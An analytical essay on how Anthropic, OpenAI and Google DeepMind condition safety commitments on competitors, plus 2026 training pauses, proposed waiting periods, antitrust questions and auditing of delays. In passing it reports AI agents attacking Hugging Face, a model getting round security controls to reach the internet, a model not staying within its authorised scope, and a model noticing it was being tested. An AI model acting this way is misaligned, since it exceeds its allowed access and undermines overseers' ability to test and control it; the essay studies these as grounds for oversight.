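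The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains three commitments about competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
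- **Every close competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

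Google DeepMind's framework has had a similar condition since February 2025. It recommends some of its measures to the whole industry, because they do little good unless other developers adopt them too, and states that Google's adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Whether Anthropic has a clear lead, and whether all close rivals have strong safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols |
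| **Who decides** | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks | Internal Google councils |
| **What the company must disclose** | That it has made an adjustment, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get regulation | Nothing specific to this condition |
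| **Known use** | None | None | None |

Anthropic had committed to stop even if its rivals did not. It gave up that commitment before any careless rival had forced it to choose whether to stop. In both February and July, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### The case Anthropic left out

None of Anthropic's three commitments requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. The policy's introduction raises this case as a concern, and it is the most likely one in a field where a new model stays in front for a median of seven weeks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already impose, it has promised to publish the comparison and to admit when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the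 2023 policy contained an obligation to pause.

OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without them, so uncertainty about rivals leaves the safeguards in place. Anthropic, by contrast, is bound to delay only if it has clear evidence about its lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Companies hide their best models for months, so evidence of either kind will often be missing, and Anthropic will then be free to proceed.

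Anthropic's first two commitments also depend on how it measures automated research. The threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if progress doubles compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by

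9 × 9 = 81.

On Epoch's index, taking the recent pace as the baseline, it would mean about 29 points a year instead of 14.5.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the company may be close to the threshold. But the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities overall. Under the July revision, the threshold also isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it gives the company another judgement to make before the commitments apply.

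### Three companies that match one another

A small example shows how much the wording of a promise to match matters. Suppose companies A, B and C all have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and competition leads each of them to weaken its safeguards as far as its promise allows. In one case, C cuts its safeguards to 5. In the other, all three are still at 8 when a fourth company, D, arrives with a competitive model, safeguards that score 2, and no promise.

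| What A, B and C have promised | C cuts to 5 | D arrives at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To match at least the weakest rival | A and B drop to 5 | All three drop to 2 |
| To stay at 8, or one point above any weaker rival | A and B drop to 6 | All three drop to 3 |
| To match the strongest rival | A and B stay at 8, and C has to return to 8 | All three stay at 8 |

If each company promises to match its weakest rival, C is in breach only until the others lower their safeguards to its level. Once everyone is at 5, all three are keeping their promises, and the next cut starts from 5. The promise in the second row resembles OpenAI's clause. It prevents a fall to the weakest level and leaves C visibly in breach, but D still sets the standard for companies that had promised much more. Matching the strongest rival protects the safeguards in both cases. It is also the most expensive promise, since A, B and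 C have to compete with D while bearing costs that D avoids.

Anthropic's commitment for highly capable models works differently again. The duty to match applies only if every close competitor is careful, so it lapses if C or D lacks strong safeguards. A could then stay at 8 or drop to 4 without breaking its promise. D wouldn't count if it were too far behind to build such a model soon, so whether the duty applies depends heavily on which competitors Anthropic considers close.

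Each company can defend its own cut by pointing out that D is worse. Suppose a company's models add half a percentage point of catastrophic risk for every point its safeguards fall short of 10. With A, B and C at 8 and D at 2, the total is roughly

3 × 1 + 4 = 7 points.

If the three drop to 3, it becomes

3 × 3.5 + 4 = 14.5 points.

Each of them is still safer than D, but together they have doubled the risk. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk should rule this out, since even one company's cut adds 2.5 points. But the condition will work only if the people who want to release the model apply it strictly.

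This sum assumes that the risks add up, which isn't always true. If D's model is as capable as A's and anyone can get it, criminals can switch to it, so relaxing A's restrictions on misuse adds little danger. Loss of control is different, because A's system can escape A's control no matter what D does. Rivals' weaker safeguards are therefore a much better reason to relax safeguards against misuse than to relax safeguards against loss of control.

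### Less time for testing

A company can also weaken its safeguards without invoking any clause, by spending less time on tests. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time and resources it gave to safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep the company's competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities had been discovered only after two months.

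OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The Decoder points out that the updated Preparedness Framework appeared shortly after these reports. OpenAI said in the framework that reasoning models let it release improvements more often, so it needed tests that could keep up and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests worked. Fortune reported that under the update, OpenAI would also stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead.

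OpenAI's answer is partly convincing, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models and a company that has already built its tests can rerun them in days. But automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of, and a one-week test will miss new dangers that take testers more than a month to find. The Financial Times' account also has independent support from METR, which tested o3 before its release. METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software around it, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance.

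Long testing periods are now expensive. At 14.5 points a year on Epoch's index, testing a model for 26 weeks instead of one would put its release behind the frontier by a further

25 × 14.5 / 52 ≈ 7 points,

more than three times the two-point lead that lasts about seven weeks. A company can avoid some of this cost by testing during training, but the results may not hold for the finished model.

Later system cards give only scattered evidence about testing time. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo found nothing egregious in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that its good behaviour proved little. Better experiments would have taken considerable time, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without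 one, on the same day that OpenAI released a competing model. Although the card doesn't show that the competitor caused the short window, it does show that a window long enough for routine tests can be too short when those tests are inconclusive.

Few cards give such dates, so outsiders can't tell whether testing periods have shortened across the industry. Testing more often isn't always better. Anthropic found that testing every three months under its 2023 policy led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It once missed the deadline by three days, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. The record since then is mixed, because Anthropic also kept Mythos from general release for months.

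### Whether a company should promise to stop alone

Anthropic's best argument for a conditional policy is that a developer that stops alone may achieve little. If a developer with a seven-week lead stops for 13 weeks, a rival has the best model for the last six weeks. The developer that stopped loses revenue and influence, and the world gets the same capability a little later from the rival. If the rival is less careful, the pause may have made things worse.

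If Anthropic paused in late 2026, the company that took over the lead would most likely be OpenAI or Google, both of which have safety frameworks and substantial safety teams. Anthropic would lose its lead, but the frontier would not obviously pass to a reckless developer. The argument against pausing is stronger if a company without such safeguards is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic is preparing for.

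A conditional promise can also support cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, each holds back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. An unconditional promise to slow down would therefore remove a reason for rivals to do the same. But the firms in the model start by holding back, whereas Anthropic's policy leaves it free to proceed until it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. A rival with the same policy would also be free to proceed until it had such evidence about Anthropic.

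The opposing argument is that such a promise fails when it is most needed. It binds a company only when no rival is close, and the company then has little reason to release an unsafe model. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticism thezvi reprints, says version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The old rule also gave managers a reason to build safeguards early, because a late safeguard could delay a valuable model. That reason is weaker if having a close competitor excuses a late safeguard.

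Defenders can reply that the old promise may have been worth less than it seemed. Anthropic had already revised it several times, and a company that expects to break a promise under pressure is better off saying so beforehand. Version 3 requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning and, if the argument about rivals plays a major role, to get approval from its board and the Trust. These requirements are a real check on the chief executive, and they make a decision to continue more visible and deliberate. But they don't make Anthropic any more likely to stop if everyone involved accepts the argument.

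Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. Anthropic has sometimes acted more cautiously than its policy requires. In November 2026 it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. None of its commitments about competitors required this. Such decisions can give recruits and rivals some reassurance, but they don't commit the company to similar caution in the future.

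Matching promises would work better if companies could see one another's safeguards and agreed on what counted as strong. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A common standard would help companies agree on whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though D in the example could still decline to adopt it.

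The law could also bind D, but it doesn't yet enforce the promises discussed here. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that fails to follow the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic addresses those requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than that policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. A company that loosened its voluntary policy because of a rival would therefore probably be criticized but not fined.

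## What happens when a company at the frontier slows down

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training in 2026, although no law required it. Their delays are the best available test of whether a leading developer can slow down without falling behind.

| Company | Period | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos | Too dangerous for public use |
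| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got round security controls and reached the internet |
| OpenAI | October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
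| Anthropic | November to January, or later | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Better protection of the model's weights and better alignment |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives the reason for the September pause.

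### What the earlier delays cost

Amodei estimates that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. He counts from February, but Anthropic announced the model only in April, so for the first two months or so the model it was holding back was unannounced. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement.

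The frontier advances by an average of 14.5 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 4.8 points in four months. OpenAI held the public lead throughout the delay, but Claude Fable 5 narrowly took first place when Anthropic released it in June. So Anthropic could apparently wait and still come out first, at least when its unreleased model started well ahead. In an October reply reprinted by thezvi, Amodei lists the delay among the choices that show Anthropic's commitment to its mission. But a company can still use a model in its own research while withholding it from the public, so the delay probably hurt Anthropic's sales more than its progress.

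OpenAI paused training because it had lost control of its own agents. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the pause and was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI paused work on Astra and slowed other development. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after resuming its largest training run.

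OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never gave an exact date. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned release. At the average pace, that delay corresponds to 0.7 to 1.9 points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index at release, so three interruptions in three months didn't push OpenAI out of the leading group, although it might have been first without them. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

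### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Delaying pretraining goes further than withholding a finished model, because Anthropic's own researchers have to wait for the model too. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, but in September he had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

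Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment and security work is exempt. The Straits Times reports that Amodei said the wait could get longer over time.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others are following, including some senior team leaders. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder for hackers to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting a new training method, it also plans to assess whether the method makes models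 harder to monitor.

### Six weeks in index points

If a six-week delay costs Anthropic six weeks of average progress at the frontier, the loss is

14.5 × 6 / 52 ≈ 1.7 points.

This is about twice the 0.8 points by which Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June, so a company could easily lose first place, but it is much smaller than the gap to the next group. Meta and SpaceXAI were about seven months behind the frontier in July, and the average gap to the best open-weight model is 8 points. A leader that waits six weeks can expect to stay competitive at the frontier, and outsiders may not be able to measure the difference.

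The estimate could be too high, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning while it waits, and by January its researchers may have better data and training methods for the new one. The estimate could also be too low. If Anthropic's index scores were rising at double the usual pace, in line with METR's estimate for well-specified tasks, a six-week delay would set it back about 3.3 points. Anthropic would also have to wait longer to use the new model in developing its successor, and the estimate leaves out the capabilities work that the transferred staff would have done.

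It also leaves out the financial effects. The hold on releases could reduce revenue directly, while the pretraining delay will affect sales only when the next model comes out. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

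Outsiders won't know how far the delay has set Anthropic back until it releases the delayed model and they can compare it with its rivals' models at that time. The models Anthropic was selling in November were already finished. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### What rivals did

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own statement. OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

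OpenAI proposes to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. OpenAI will publish its own perplexity results over time, despite their commercial sensitivity.

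Perplexity figures could help rivals see whether a company is still advancing. But companies would have to test their models on the same text and allow for differences in how the models split it into tokens. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the skills a model gains through reinforcement learning.

Neither the statement nor Altman's post announcing it promised a delay to match Anthropic's. In the post, Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). Tech Trenches objects that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

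Google kept releasing models after Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed a version of Amodei's September proposal. He did so within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, Business Today reported, so it too was willing to limit a launch. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases preceded the November essay, so they can't be a response to it, though they show that support for slowing down had little visible effect on Google's schedule.

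The same was true of Anthropic, which released three models that autumn while calling for a slower pace. A company that slows down alone shows its rivals that they could survive a delay, but it also gives them six weeks to catch up. Altman gave up little on the day he matched an offer to admit evaluators, but OpenAI would immediately lose progress if it matched a training delay.

### From an option to pause to a speed limit

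Anthropic's first offer was more conditional. In June it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, because AI models might soon be able to build their own successors (Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*). It expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It doubted that one company slowing down alone would achieve much, since this would mainly change who was in front.

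By late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the ability to slow AI development as companies came close to automating AI research. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies had to coordinate to survive it.

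In September Amodei explained why he now supported slowing down after rejecting the idea in 2023. The models of 2023 could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so he thought studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

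His plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Holland & Knight describes how the second step might work. A model that could, for example, break into software at a given success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could continue. Companies might also restrict computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

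By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block a dangerous model's training or internal use as well as its release. It would also make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend that period. The wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would give people time to study a model before it influenced its successor.

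The plan is much stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Tech Trenches, citing Politico's report of 16 October, says that under the draft only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the danger was imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The November essay doesn't name a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit.

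### How much a waiting period slows research

A 60-day wait doesn't stop research for 60 days, because the developer can keep using its previous model. Suppose a new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did. Work that takes w days with the old model would take w / r days with the new one, so the wait costs

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
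|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait slows a developer down only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, but much more when a new model suddenly speeds up research. A limit on runaway self-improvement should work this way. However, a developer could reduce the slowdown by training new models in many small steps, or by arguing that a model didn't advance the frontier and so the wait didn't apply.

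Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect over several generations. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. That is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a full year would require

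365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days.

The true figure would probably be higher, since the 14-day wait caused 2.6 days of delay for each day waited and that ratio seems to fall as waits get longer. These numbers depend on a speculative model of how AI will accelerate research. They also measure only the delay, not the benefit of waiting if testers found a serious fault in that time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he should stop.

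Anthropic has a competitive reason to set its own wait at 14 days while asking for a law that requires 60 or more. A new leading model usually stays in front for less than 60 days, so if Anthropic alone waited that long, a rival might be using a better model for research before Anthropic started using its own. A law would impose the same wait on every company at the frontier.

### Antitrust law

Companies could also agree to wait without a law requiring it, but this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on competition, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge these by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including price-fixing and agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause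 could count as a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

The legal risk depends on how firm the arrangement is. If each company decides for itself to stop, under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. The companies have a weaker defence if they contract with one another than if each signs its own contract with a shared auditor that calls a pause when a model fails a test. Even with the auditor, though, one company's failed test would delay another company's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. The terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

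A court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risk, since most of the potential victims have no part in the companies' dealings. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of up to three times the loss, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he argues that the same legal risks can deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information.

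Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The response was mostly unfriendly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies with aligned commercial interests writing the rules under a waiver. Some lawmakers also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). The American Conservative raised the same objection in the title of its article, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

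OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He and Amodei may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. US authorities have said that companies can lawfully share information about cybersecurity, and comparing safety tests is similar. Agreeing on how fast to train models looks much more like restricting output.

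The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could keep prices high whether or not it made anyone safer. A statute would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies that obey a mandatory waiting period set by a legislature aren't conspiring. It would still favour large companies, though. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also objects that Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator, since Amodei says little about how to ensure that officials who could block a model stay trustworthy.

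### Opposition in Washington and competition from China

A law needs political support that Amodei doesn't yet have. On 29 September, the day President Trump presented the White House accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposes a slowdown, which would reduce his company's chip sales. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and finds growing support for new restrictions, but Trump could still veto a bill.

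American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them, while Epoch puts the average lead at seven months. A six-week delay by every American company would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If Gould and Bostock are right about a 60-day wait, the resulting 126-day delay would eventually use up more than half of that lead, provided Chinese developers kept their old pace.

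If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might not choose to do the same. But they learn from the leaders' releases, so they would probably slow somewhat anyway. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by keeping export controls while seeking safety agreements with China. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They can use it to warn each other about accidents, but not to verify that a Chinese company has stopped training a model.

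### Checking a delay from outside

Even an American delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. If late chips or a faulty dataset would have made the company miss November anyway, it could present the delay as caution.

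Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches complains that the company first described the delay to investors as a risk and then, after its shares were listed, presented it to the public as safety leadership.

That criticism of the publicity is fair, but the earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable because a false prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also came before the planned start in November, so Anthropic didn't invent the postponement after missing its date. The filing doesn't confirm everything in the essay, since it gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay, and Amodei added alignment.

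Embedded evaluators could check much more. With METR's level of access at Anthropic, they might compare planning documents written before the decision with the later schedule. They could use records of computing jobs to see when pretraining started and whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. They could also check whether the transferred employees had stopped working on capabilities. They would have more trouble working out what would have happened without the delay, or classifying research that improves both safety and capability. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge how to classify such research, but according to Tech Trenches he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day rule or publish the records.

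A November proposal would make part of this easier to verify. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new checkpoint. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The developer would then wait a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and eventually 90, before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. It could keep training the model in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a named checkpoint.

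The hash proves that the developer had those exact weights by the filing date, without revealing them, but it can't show that the developer left them unused during the wait. To check that, an auditor needs records of what ran on the company's chips and some assurance that the records are complete. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their models. Their result applies here because a company that doesn't trust anyone else's records has a reason to race in secret.

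The auditor also has to be credible. thezvi doubts that required tests and audits will constrain developers unless somebody can act on the results. The American Conservative questions the independence of Anthropic's evaluators. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. An evaluator with that much revenue at stake could still report honestly on when a training run began. But a competitor deciding whether to delay its own next model would have more reason to believe the report if a regulator had chosen and paid the evaluator.
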